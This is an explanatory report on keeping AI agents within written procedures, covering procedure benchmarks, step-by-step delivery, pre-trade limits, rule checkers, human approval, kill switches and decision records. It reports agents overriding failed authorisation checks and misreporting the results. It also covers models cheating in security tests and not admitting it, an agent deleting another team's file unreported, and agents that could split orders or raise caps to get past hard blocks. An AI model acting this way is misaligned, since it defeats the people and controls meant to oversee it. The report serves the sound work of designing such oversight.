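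The structure of a procedure can matter as much as its length. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, draws 397 test cases with 3,422 subtasks from 23 real business scenarios. It separates procedures that offer many options at one point from those with long chains of branches. As Nandi and colleagues point out, SOP-Maze supplies no tools, so it tests an agent's decisions more than its execution of a whole procedure.

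Long company handbooks are even harder for agents to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages and simulated services such as email and a calendar. A run passes only if the agent does everything required and nothing forbidden. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of runs, and the best from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Many failed runs missed only one requirement. Allowing one miss per run raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, but the missed requirement was often an important one, such as an approval or a hold.

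In one of these tasks, the handbook required a manager's approval for any unexplained item above $5,000. An analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the account, mistook the analyst for the financial controller, cleared the item, and told the real controller that everything was in order. In another task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 searched for their authorisation, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway because a vice-president had asked for it by email. Both agents performed the prescribed check and then acted against its result, so a log of completed steps would have looked satisfactory.

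Panavas and colleagues ran each task four times and published the average pass rate, but not pass^4, the share of tasks the agent passes in all four runs. With an average of 36.2%, pass^4 could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 36.2%, if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

### Releasing one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) is the fullest comparison of a step server with a whole-procedure prompt. It reports 15,475 trials on 13 SOP-Bench domains with four open-weight models: three large Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, GLM 5 and DeepSeek V3.2) and a small French one (Ministral 3 8B). Both designs used the same procedure text. With the whole-procedure prompt, the model received all of the text at the start. With the step server, the model called a tool named run_sop, received one step, carried it out, reported the result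 and called the tool again.

An initial rewrite of the procedures had a larger effect on accuracy than the choice of design. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 61% of tasks correctly with the original wording in the prompt and 83% with the rewritten version. The rewritten version named the exact tool for each step, gave the thresholds for each decision, explained what to do in unusual cases, and marked requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD. Adding only the capitalised words made almost no difference.

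For each trial, Schabert and Peters used the trace, the software's own record of which tools the model called, to determine whether it had followed the procedure. A trial counts as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools the task was expected to need. A correct answer from a trial below that line is an ungrounded answer: the model got the right result without carrying out the steps that were meant to produce it. Grounded accuracy is the share of all trials that were both correct and adherent. The table gives the results on 12 domains, with the whole-procedure prompt before each arrow and the step server after it. (They left the thirteenth out of this comparison because its many branches defeated the measure.)

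| Model | Adherent trials | Ungrounded answers, share of trials | Grounded accuracy | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

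Under the step server, adherence rose for every model and ungrounded answers nearly disappeared. Ministral's grounded accuracy rose 6.5 points, but about two thirds of that gain came from answers it had previously got right without following the steps. Its total number of correct answers also rose, but that increase could be due to chance. The three large models all gave fewer correct answers, and those losses are too large to be due to chance.

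Ungrounded answers were concentrated in the domain covering checks on business customers. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers there came from trials where it skipped the required checks. Under the step server, that share fell to zero for the three large models and 8% for Ministral, but the models also gave fewer correct answers. DeepSeek V3.2 was right in 73 of 90 cases with the full prompt and 35 of 90 under the step server. It had skipped the checks in 36 of those 73 cases. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have preferred the agent with the full prompt, even though it approved or rejected many customers without the required checks.

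A fault in the benchmark produced a similar contrast, because an agent that follows a procedure faithfully also reproduces its mistakes. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because its barcode tool contradicted the official answers in 41% of cases. In a preliminary study, DeepSeek V3.2 had scored 57% on that procedure with the full prompt by ignoring the tool and reading the barcode result from the input data. Under the step server, it used the faulty tool as instructed and scored 45%.

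The step server also made runs more consistent, but clearly so only for GLM 5 and DeepSeek V3.2. On the dangerous goods procedure, which has no branches, GLM 5 used six different sequences of tool calls with the full prompt and one with the step server. Ministral averaged 20 different sequences per domain with the full prompt, even among its adherent trials, and used more with the step server.

The step server helped most where models had been skipping steps. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points in detecting falsified web traffic and by 13.3 in patient registration. Accuracy fell most in procedures with many branches, by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14 in the harder of two procedures for detecting referral fraud. In such procedures, a model may need to see a later instruction to interpret the current one.

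The order of instructions can also cause errors. In a pilot of the customer-service procedure, the step server scored 14 points below the full prompt. The step records showed that the model reached the conditions for escalating a complaint before those for treating it as resolved, so it escalated complaints that it should have closed. Another agent reversed the order in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

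Step-by-step delivery costs 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as giving the model the full prompt and takes 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the software resends the whole conversation at every step. Storing the repeated text would reduce the extra cost. Ministral with step-by-step delivery still cost about 1 cent per trial, half as much as Kimi K2.5 with the full prompt, but it carried out the steps and was right in 67.5% of trials, compared with Kimi's 85.5%.

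### What the adherence measure misses

Calling half of the expected tools is a low threshold for adherence. If the trader's procedure needs four tools (prices, averages, news and decision table), an agent that computes the averages and buys without reading the news counts as adherent. The measure also does not capture the order of the calls, the inputs the model gave, or whether the model used the results. Both handbook failures described above could have counted as adherent.

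The step server raises adherence with thresholds from 30% to 70% of the expected tools. If a trial must include every expected tool to count as adherent, however, the step server lowers adherence for the stronger models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

The stricter figures aren't reliable either, because SOP-Bench has no authoritative list of the tools each task requires. Schabert and Peters tried to infer one from correct runs. A list based on full-prompt runs made the step server look worse, and one based on step-server runs made the full prompt look worse by a similar amount. They conclude that the fall in ungrounded answers holds for Ministral under every definition they tried, but depends on the definition for the three large models.

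Part of the improvement also comes from the design itself, because the server withholds each step until the model has reported on the previous one. Before the main trials, Schabert and Peters corrected errors in several procedures using records from step server runs on the same tasks they later scored. The corrections may therefore suit the step server better than the full prompt.

### When step-by-step delivery harms weak models

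Yu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for small models. They converted the SOPBench rules into a structured pseudo-program and compared three ways of delivering them: the official prose, the full pseudo-program in the prompt, and the pseudo-program showing only the current part. On the banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4%, 86.4% and 92.8%, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, passed 60.8%, 75.2% and 48.8%. Compared with the full pseudo-program, showing only the current part raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 26.

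These results probably differ from Ministral's because the model has to do more bookkeeping. In Schabert and Peters's design, the model reports a result and receives the next step. In Yu and colleagues' design, the model must open a subroutine, return from it with evidence, select a branch and declare completion, all through a separate tool. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak models' losses to poor spontaneous tracking of their place in the procedure. A step server can relieve a weak model of this work only if the server keeps track of the model's place.

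Another variant showed the current part first, with the complete pseudo-program below it. For strong models, this preserved much of the improvement in refusing requests that the rules forbid. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from directing the model's attention to the current step, so an operator may not need to hide the rest. That would be useful for branching procedures, where models need to look ahead.

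### A program that calls the model

In Qiu and colleagues' system, an expert writes the procedure as source code, called a blueprint. An engine runs the blueprint and calls the model at marked points to carry out subtasks, each with its own instructions and a required reply format. The model can reason freely within a subtask but never chooses the next one.

TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under rules such as a maximum budget or never visiting the same restaurant twice. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint system produced plans that satisfied every rule in 35.56% of cases. ATLAS, a system in which several agents divide the planning, reached 18% with the same model, and an agent that chose all its own steps reached 10.4%. The blueprint keeps a list of the restaurants already used and removes them from the options before the model chooses, so the model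 cannot repeat one.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the blueprint system had scored higher because it was given more rules. They wrote all 13 of its rules into the prompts of the other systems and ran 100 tasks again. The blueprint system scored 37.2, and ATLAS, the best of the others, scored 24.5. A model can still break a rule in its prompt unless a program has removed the forbidden option.

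The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Qiu and colleagues report 1,000 test tasks, but 35.56% is not a whole number of plans out of 1,000, or out of 3,000 over their three repetitions. It matches 64 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set, so the systems may have faced different tasks. They also count only 11 breaches of common-sense rules for their system, against 275 for ATLAS, although their pass rates imply that about 46% of its plans broke at least one such rule. They define the score in the follow-up test as the average share of rules satisfied, but by that definition their main results imply that the blueprint system should have scored about 71.

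The blueprint was no better at following rules that were not coded into it. It had few checks for customers' explicit requests, such as a budget, and it broke 336 such requests, while ATLAS broke 265. Its lead over ATLAS also shrank with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 40% against 35%. On simulated science experiments, the blueprint solved more tasks than an agent that chose its own steps, but both failed at tasks that required discovering something that could not be written into the procedure in advance.

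Qiu and colleagues also describe two systems in daily use at the Chinese company Alibaba. One diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. An engineer used to spend about 30 minutes on each case, and the system now drafts a report in about five. The other sorts crash reports from a phone app. Its share of false alarms fell from 30% to 8% because the program stops and refers the case to a person when it cannot find the faulty code. Previously, a freely acting agent would make up a cause. Each system calls the model twice per incident, and an engineer reviews every draft. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, with no control group.

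Writing a blueprint takes relatively little work. The memory procedure has 332 lines of code, and one for employees' leave requests has 87. People working with an AI assistant completed over 90% of 53 such procedures within five rounds of conversation. Many of the rest stalled because someone first had to resolve contradictions in the business rules.

### Whether a model should control loops and branches

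*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first design is a mistake in principle. It divides the work in a procedure into two kinds. One kind, such as understanding a text or judging a result, has no answer fixed in advance, and language models are good at it. The other kind, which includes loops, branches and the order of steps, is correct only if it runs exactly as written. Programming languages guarantee this, but a model can't, because it chooses each step by sampling from probabilities. For example, a model controlling a task to summarise eight web pages may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early, while a three-line loop visits all eight.

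They conclude that better models will not remove the problem. A stronger model makes fewer errors per step, but its chance of a flawless run still falls as the run gets longer. They reject the usual remedies because each still leaves room for error. A retry is another sampled decision, and a plan the model writes in advance may be wrong. Software can force the model to name its next step in a valid format, but the step may still be wrong.

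This is correct as a point about guarantees, but how much it matters in practice depends on the error rate and the length of the run. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a twenty-step run fails almost one time in five. At 99.99%, it fails about once in 500. An operator may reasonably accept that risk for a short procedure where a failure has mild consequences. A trader who checks 30 shares every evening has little reason to accept any risk of missing one, because a loop takes only three lines of code.

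Qi and colleagues support the argument with an agent that operates a computer through its screen. On three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks, using at most 15 steps for each. Its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The gain is large, but they built the agent for those three parts, and the comparison does not separate the effect of coded control from that of the agent's other features.

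The results of Schabert and Peters look like a counterexample. When their step server set the order of steps instead of the model, the accuracy of the three large models fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points. If sampling the next step were such a serious weakness, removing it should have raised accuracy.

Much of the loss is in ungrounded answers, which are correct answers that the models had reached without following the procedure. All other correct answers are grounded. For DeepSeek V3.2, ungrounded answers fell by 2.9 points and grounded ones rose slightly, so ungrounded answers account for the whole decline. They account for 2.1 of the 3.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 1.9 of the 4.7 for GLM 5. Qi and colleagues claim that a program makes the required steps run, and a correct answer reached without those steps is not evidence against this claim.

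The remaining loss seems to come mainly from branches. Schabert and Peters repeated the analysis without customer service and video classification, two branching domains whose lists of expected tools they had inferred from correct full-prompt runs. On the other ten domains, grounded accuracy no longer fell for any of the large models. It rose by 5 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by less than 1 point, within chance variation, for the other two. Their server fixed the order of steps but left the model to choose each branch without seeing where it led. Qi and colleagues recommend that the program evaluate every condition that can be coded, so the model would not need to look ahead. Schabert and Peters suggest such a server as future work.

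The accuracy figures weaken the case for coded control. With the full prompt, Kimi K2.5 was adherent in 95% of trials but still got about 12% of its answers wrong, and raising adherence to 99% did not make its answers more accurate. Most of its errors must therefore have occurred within the steps, for example in interpreting what a tool returned, where controlling the order of steps cannot prevent them. With a strong model, coded control gives an operator a predictable run and a complete record, but the operator should not count on more correct answers. With a weak model that loses track of the steps, it may also improve accuracy.

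Qi and colleagues accept that a model may do better in charge of open-ended work whose structure nobody knows beforehand. The trader's process includes a little of this work. If a data supplier changes the layout of its price file, the program will stop at the first share, and an agent that is free to choose its own steps can then investigate the cause. The trader can give that agent access to the price files but no way to place orders.

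## Limits and approvals on each action

An agent without a tool for placing orders cannot place a bad order, but the agent that runs the trader's evening procedure needs that tool. Because the surrounding software carries out the agent's requests, the trader can have the software check each request first.

A fixed limit is a comparison in ordinary code, such as "reject any order above $50,000", and it gives the same answer every time. A second model can read the request and the rules and judge whether the action is acceptable. It can consider things that no formula covers, such as the wording of a headline, but its verdicts may vary from run to run. The software can also hold the request until a person approves it. When these checks are used together, a fixed limit can reject the plainly wrong orders so that a person has fewer to read.

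### Pre-trade controls

Trading firms relied on fixed limits long before they had language models. In the European Union, a firm whose software decides the price, size or timing of its orders must check every order before sending it to an exchange. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, explained the required checks in a February briefing, after looking into firms' practices following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The briefing isn't binding, but the controls it describes are. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the underlying regulation, defines them. The law doesn't require private clients to use these controls, but the trader could copy them with limits like those in the last column.

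| Control | What it stops | The trader's version |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders at prices outside a set range | No purchase more than 2% above the last traded price |
| Maximum order value | Orders for an unusually large sum | $50,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for an unusually large number of shares | 5,000 shares |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 100 messages an evening |
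| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | One purchase of each share per day |

The value and volume limits catch different faults. Suppose a data supplier misplaces a decimal point and reports a $100 share at $1, and the trader's stop is at $0.99. The $1,000 loss limit would allow 100,000 shares, and the cap in the trader's rule (50,000 / P) reduces the order to 50,000. A value limit that uses the same wrong price calculates a cost of $50,000 and accepts the order, which would really cost $5 million, but the volume limit rejects it because it counts only shares.

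ESMA expects firms to set each limit using data and to record their reasons. They should consider the full range of orders that their trading signals could produce, and whether the signals come from deterministic technology. An agent that types in the share count itself could enter almost any number, so these checks matter for agents. Firms should also count how often each limit triggers. If a limit rejects orders every week, either it is too tight or something upstream is faulty.

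### Hard and soft blocks

Firms must have hard blocks, which are limits that a trader cannot override, even with a colleague's consent. Under ESMA's guidance, a firm should change these limits only after a review involving its risk management and compliance staff. Firms may also use soft blocks, which have a lower threshold and only warn the trader. The trader may then proceed, but ESMA recommends that this should take some effort, such as re-entering the order details.

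Warnings may do little to prevent a mistake, as an accident at Citigroup's London office in May 2022 showed. According to LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*, a trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million created one worth $444 billion, then dismissed a pop-up without scrolling down to read all its warnings. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* lists 711 alerts, including 65 hard blocks; the rest were soft. No hard block applied to the total value of the basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had one. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, and regulators fined it £61.6 million.

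Soft blocks are probably even weaker against an agent. Re-entering an order takes a person time and attention, but an agent can do it immediately. The software should send the warning to the trader and hold the order until the trader replies. A hard block works only if the agent has no access to the settings. Otherwise, the agent might raise the cap to get an order through.

### Split orders

A cap on single orders does not limit how much an agent can buy in total. Suppose the trader's rule produces an order for 200 shares at $100, with the stop at $95. The agent sends the order, the broker's confirmation arrives late, and the agent assumes the order failed and sends it again. After four retries it has bought 1,000 shares. Each $20,000 order is under the $50,000 cap, but together they come to $100,000, half the trader's capital. The loss at the stop would be $5,000 instead of $1,000.

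An agent could also split an order on purpose. If the cap rejects a $100,000 purchase, the agent may divide it into five smaller ones to complete its task. ESMA regards this as circumventing a hard block, and firms must prevent it. But trading software often has a legitimate reason to split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, which is to get a better price. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check that the running total of the child orders doesn't exceed the parent.

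The trader's software can keep a running total of completed purchases and open orders for each stock. With a $50,000 cap on that total, the first two $20,000 orders pass and the third fails, because it would bring the total to $60,000. By then the trader has $2,000 at risk, twice the limit for one trade. A running limit on the possible loss would have stopped the second order. The written rule has to change too, because "no order may exceed $50,000" allows any number of orders.

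### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program had stopped counting the shares it had traded for each order. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders. One of the router's functions, which Knight stopped using in 2003, had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.

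In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so when trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code without its counter. It kept sending child orders for 212 customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others.

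Several ordinary limits could have contained the error. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule on brokers' market access, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

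### A written procedure, a judging model and a rule checker

Some rules concern the order of events. For example, the trader doesn't want the agent to buy a company's shares until it has read that day's news about the company. A check that examines one request at a time can't enforce this rule, because the purchase looks normal by itself.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a rule checker that can. It treats a run as a sequence of tool calls and writes each rule as a contract, which states what the agent must do and what it can assume about its environment. The contracts use temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before or after what. The trader's requirement would be

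(¬buy U news) ∨ G ¬buy

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The formula means that the agent does not buy until it has read the news, or it never buys. The checker tracks the formula as a machine with two main states. It starts in "news not read", moves to "news read" when the agent calls the news tool, and rejects any purchase attempted before then. The trader would need one machine for each share. Counters track totals, such as the number of orders sent. The checking uses no language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict. After a rejection, the agent receives a message naming the contract and, where possible, the step it must take first.

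Xiao and colleagues tested the checker on SOPBench, the customer-service benchmark, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The model attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including some that the rules forbid. They compared four setups: no procedure, the written procedure in the prompt, a second model judging each call, and the rule checker.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median time per task |
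|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
| Written procedure | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s more |
| Judging model | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s more |
| Rule checker | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s more |

Both percentages matter, because software that rejected every request would block all the forbidden ones. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a day, of which its rules permit 900. At these rates, the agent with the written procedure would complete 576 of the permitted requests and block 94 of the 100 forbidden ones. With the judging model, it would complete 216 and block 98. Staff would then have to handle 360 more permitted requests in exchange for blocking four more forbidden ones, and they might well switch the judging model off. With the rule checker, the agent would complete 810 and block 98.

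The written procedure and the judging model did much worse as the number of rules grew. With the written procedure, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks that had one or two rules, but only 18% of those with ten or more. With the judging model, completion fell from 68% to 6%. With the rule checker, completion stayed at or above 77%. When the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the original agent, the written procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. The rule checker still blocked 98%, although completion of permitted tasks fell to 68%.

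The comparison probably overstates the rule checker's advantage. SOPBench supplies its rules in a structured form, whereas most companies would first have to translate their policies into that form, which introduces errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and a current one would probably refuse fewer permitted requests. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the checker.

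The results were weaker in another test in the same paper. Xiao and colleagues applied the contracts to recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, and the checker caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. They attribute the misses to gaps in the set of contracts. The checker wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

A rule checker also can't assess meaning. It can make the agent open the news before buying, but it can't check whether the agent understood it. A second model may be more useful for that. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent runs, the rule checker identified unsafe behaviour better than GPT-4o did, but AgentAuditor, which gives a judging model a memory of earlier cases, did better than both. The trader could use a rule checker for sequence and totals, have a second model read the headlines independently, and review any share on which the agent and the second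 model disagree.

### Approval by a person

A person can catch a misread headline that the limits miss, but only if the approval request contains enough information. "Buy 200 shares at $100?" is too little. The trader also needs to see the stop, the possible loss, any existing holding in the share, and the row of the decision table that applied. The request should also include the headlines, because the agent's verdict of "not adverse" most needs checking.

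The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a workflow that sends a model's draft to a reviewer by email or chat. The software publishes the draft if the reviewer approves it, starts a separate procedure if the reviewer rejects it, and sends the request to a manager if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. For a trade, the safest default is to place no order if nobody answers.

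Prices can move while a request waits. Suppose the trader takes an hour to approve the purchase of 200 shares, and the price rises from $100 to $103 in that time. With the stop still at $95, each share can now lose $8, so the possible loss is $1,600. The software must check the limits again after the approval, just before it sends the order.

Whether approval is practical depends on how often the agent acts. The trader's 30 shares might produce about 30 purchase signals a year, which would take the trader an hour to review at two minutes each. An agent that traded once a second would produce 23,400 requests in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, and reviewing them at the same pace would take 780 hours. The rule checker on SOPBench was much faster, typically needing about a tenth of a millisecond per call.

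Approval steps are rare even where speed is not an obstacle. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which people automate tasks by connecting apps in a diagram. Only 167 templates (2.78%) had an approval step between a language model and an external action, such as sending an email. In 1,592 (26.52%), the model's output led directly to the action. In another 2,509 (41.80%), it first passed through software logic, such as a condition or a format check. The researchers could not trace a path from a model to an external action in the remaining templates. Among those with a traceable path, 3.9% had an approval step.

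These are published designs, many of them probably tutorials, and companies may add approvals before using them. The researchers searched for specific step types and phrases, so they may have missed other forms of human control, such as saving an email as a draft for someone to send. Some external actions, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet, hardly need approval.

### Kill switches and circuit breakers

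Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that firms probably cannot expect a person to check everything an agent does (*Agents of change*, 2026). Her remark covered both shopping and trading agents. Adoni reports that Breeden linked the problem to the speed of agentic trading when she answered questions at the same conference.

The objection is decisive for an agent that trades every second but weak for one that trades 30 times a year. It also doesn't rule out letting small orders through under fixed limits and asking a person to approve only large or unusual ones. This would reduce the risk that reviewers stop reading the requests, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings.

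Breeden suggested exploring safeguards similar to kill switches and circuit breakers, which can stop trading without anyone reviewing each order. A kill switch stops one firm's activity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. With a circuit breaker, the exchange pauses all trading in a share or a whole market when prices move too sharply, whoever caused the movement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have mechanisms to manage volatility.

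A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so somebody has to use it quickly. Knight had no procedure for halting its router, and its staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of trading.

The trader should decide in advance what a kill switch will cancel. Adoni reports that Robinhood's customers can disconnect an agent instantly, but disconnecting it does not necessarily cancel the orders it has already placed. Cancelling every open order is also risky, because that would include the stop orders that limit the trader's losses. A better switch would disconnect the agent and cancel its unfilled buy orders, but leave the stop orders in place.

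Limits on individual actions cannot prevent a crash that many agents cause together. Breeden warned that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify market swings. If 10,000 agents each sell $20,000 of the same share within a minute, each order is within a $50,000 cap, but together they sell $200 million. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that could show which design features lead to such herding.

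## Monitoring a run and recording what was done

A kill switch helps only if somebody notices in time that a run has gone wrong, and anyone who investigates the run later needs a record of it. A run can leave two kinds of record: the trace, in which the software stores each tool call with its time and result, and the agent's own account, such as "I read the news on all four companies and found nothing adverse".

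### The trace and the agent's account

The software adds an entry to the trace only when it carries out a call, so the trace can show that a step took place. If the agent never calls the news tool, the trace contains no news call. The agent's own account has no such link to events, because the model generates it like any other text and can write "I read the news" whether or not the agent did. An ungrounded answer can therefore come with a convincing description of the skipped steps.

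Like a rule checker, the trace cannot show whether the agent understood what it read. It also covers only what passes through the logging software, so if the agent can run its own code on the trader's computer, a program that opened twenty files may appear as a single entry. The software has to keep the trace where the agent cannot edit it.

The model writes the reports that a step server collects, so they are the agent's own account of what it did, even though they can look like a trace.

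### How often agents take shortcuts and misreport them

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for both problems in its security tests, where a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code without leaving the permitted area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. A second model read the full record of each run to find cheating attempts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat, from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. The true rates may be higher because the second model may have missed some attempts.

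AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

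AISI's tasks involve attacking computers, so the rates may not apply to office work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest figure mentioned in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

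With differences this large, a single cheating rate for "AI agents" would mean little. Even one model's average can be misleading, because an agent that averages 8% might cheat occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or always in two and never in the others. A trader whose process resembled one of those two would then have a serious problem.

Telling models in the prompt not to take shortcuts reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited all 1,518 traces. Without a ban, cheating contributed to 37.1% of successful runs. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when only honest solutions were counted. The strictest ban cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a ban made cheating more common in four models. Earlier audits of similar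 tests found far less cheating, and one by a US government agency found it in only 0.3% of logs. The measured rate may therefore depend heavily on which models an auditor tests and how closely the auditor reads the traces.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents in everyday use from public posts. About 79% describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate because people rarely post about runs that went well.

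### What a decision record must contain

The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told Adoni that if a dispute over an agent's trades reaches court, the first question may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. An outsider needs enough information to repeat the calculations and judge the steps that have no formula.

| Item | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Whether the trader had authorised this kind of action |
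| Version of the rules | Which decision table applied that day, and which tests it had passed |
| Version of the model and its prompt | Whether the agent's behaviour changed when the model or prompt did |
| Inputs | Whether the rules give the same outcome again |
| Each call and its result | Which steps ran |
| Blocks and warnings | What the agent attempted without success |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the action, and on what information |
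| Timestamps | Whether the news check came before the order |

The record should include the inputs themselves, because the content behind a link may change. News sites edit their articles, and data suppliers restate old prices after a company splits its shares. The record should also include the model's exact replies, because running the model again may produce a different reply, and its provider may have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

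Current logs usually record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these records are not enough when people and AI share a high-risk task, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or how people exercise oversight. In Citigroup's accident, for example, a log entry reading "warning dismissed" would not have shown that the trader saw only part of the list of warnings. When software asks a person for approval, it should therefore store what it displayed as well as the answer.

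Below is one entry for the trader's evening procedure, with an invented company and New York times.

| Item or time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 3 December 2026, share 17 of 30, Alder Tools |
| Mandate | Trader's instruction of 2 November: check 30 listed shares each evening, propose purchases under the rule, send no order without approval |
| Rules | Decision table version 7, approved by the trader on 1 November after passing all tests |
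| Model | Model X, release 2.1, with prompt version 4 |
| 18:04:10 | Price tool returns 201 closing prices, the latest $100.00; stop file returns $95.00 |
| 18:04:11 | Averages program returns $92.01 (50-day) and $92.03 (200-day) for yesterday, $92.08 and $92.04 for today; crossing: yes |
| 18:04:13 | News tool returns three headlines, stored in full |
| 18:04:17 | Agent's verdict on the news: "not adverse" |
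| 18:04:19 | Decision table receives "yes", "not adverse" and 5%; row 4 applies; result: 200 shares |
| 18:04:24 | Agent requests an order for 2,000 shares; software blocks it because $200,000 exceeds the $50,000 cap |
| 18:04:31 | Agent requests an order for 200 shares at no more than $100, with the stop at $95; software holds it for approval |
| 18:40:05 | Trader approves; the screen displayed the headlines, row 4, the stop, existing holdings and a possible loss of $1,000 |
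| 18:40:06 | Software checks the limits again and sends the order for the next morning |
| 4 December, 09:30:02 | Broker confirms the purchase of 200 shares at $99.90; software places the stop order |

An outsider can recompute the averages from the stored prices, apply version 7 of the table and arrive at 200 shares. (The program needs 201 prices because yesterday's 200-day average starts one day earlier than today's.) No one can recompute the "not adverse" verdict, but the outsider can read the three headlines and decide whether it was reasonable.

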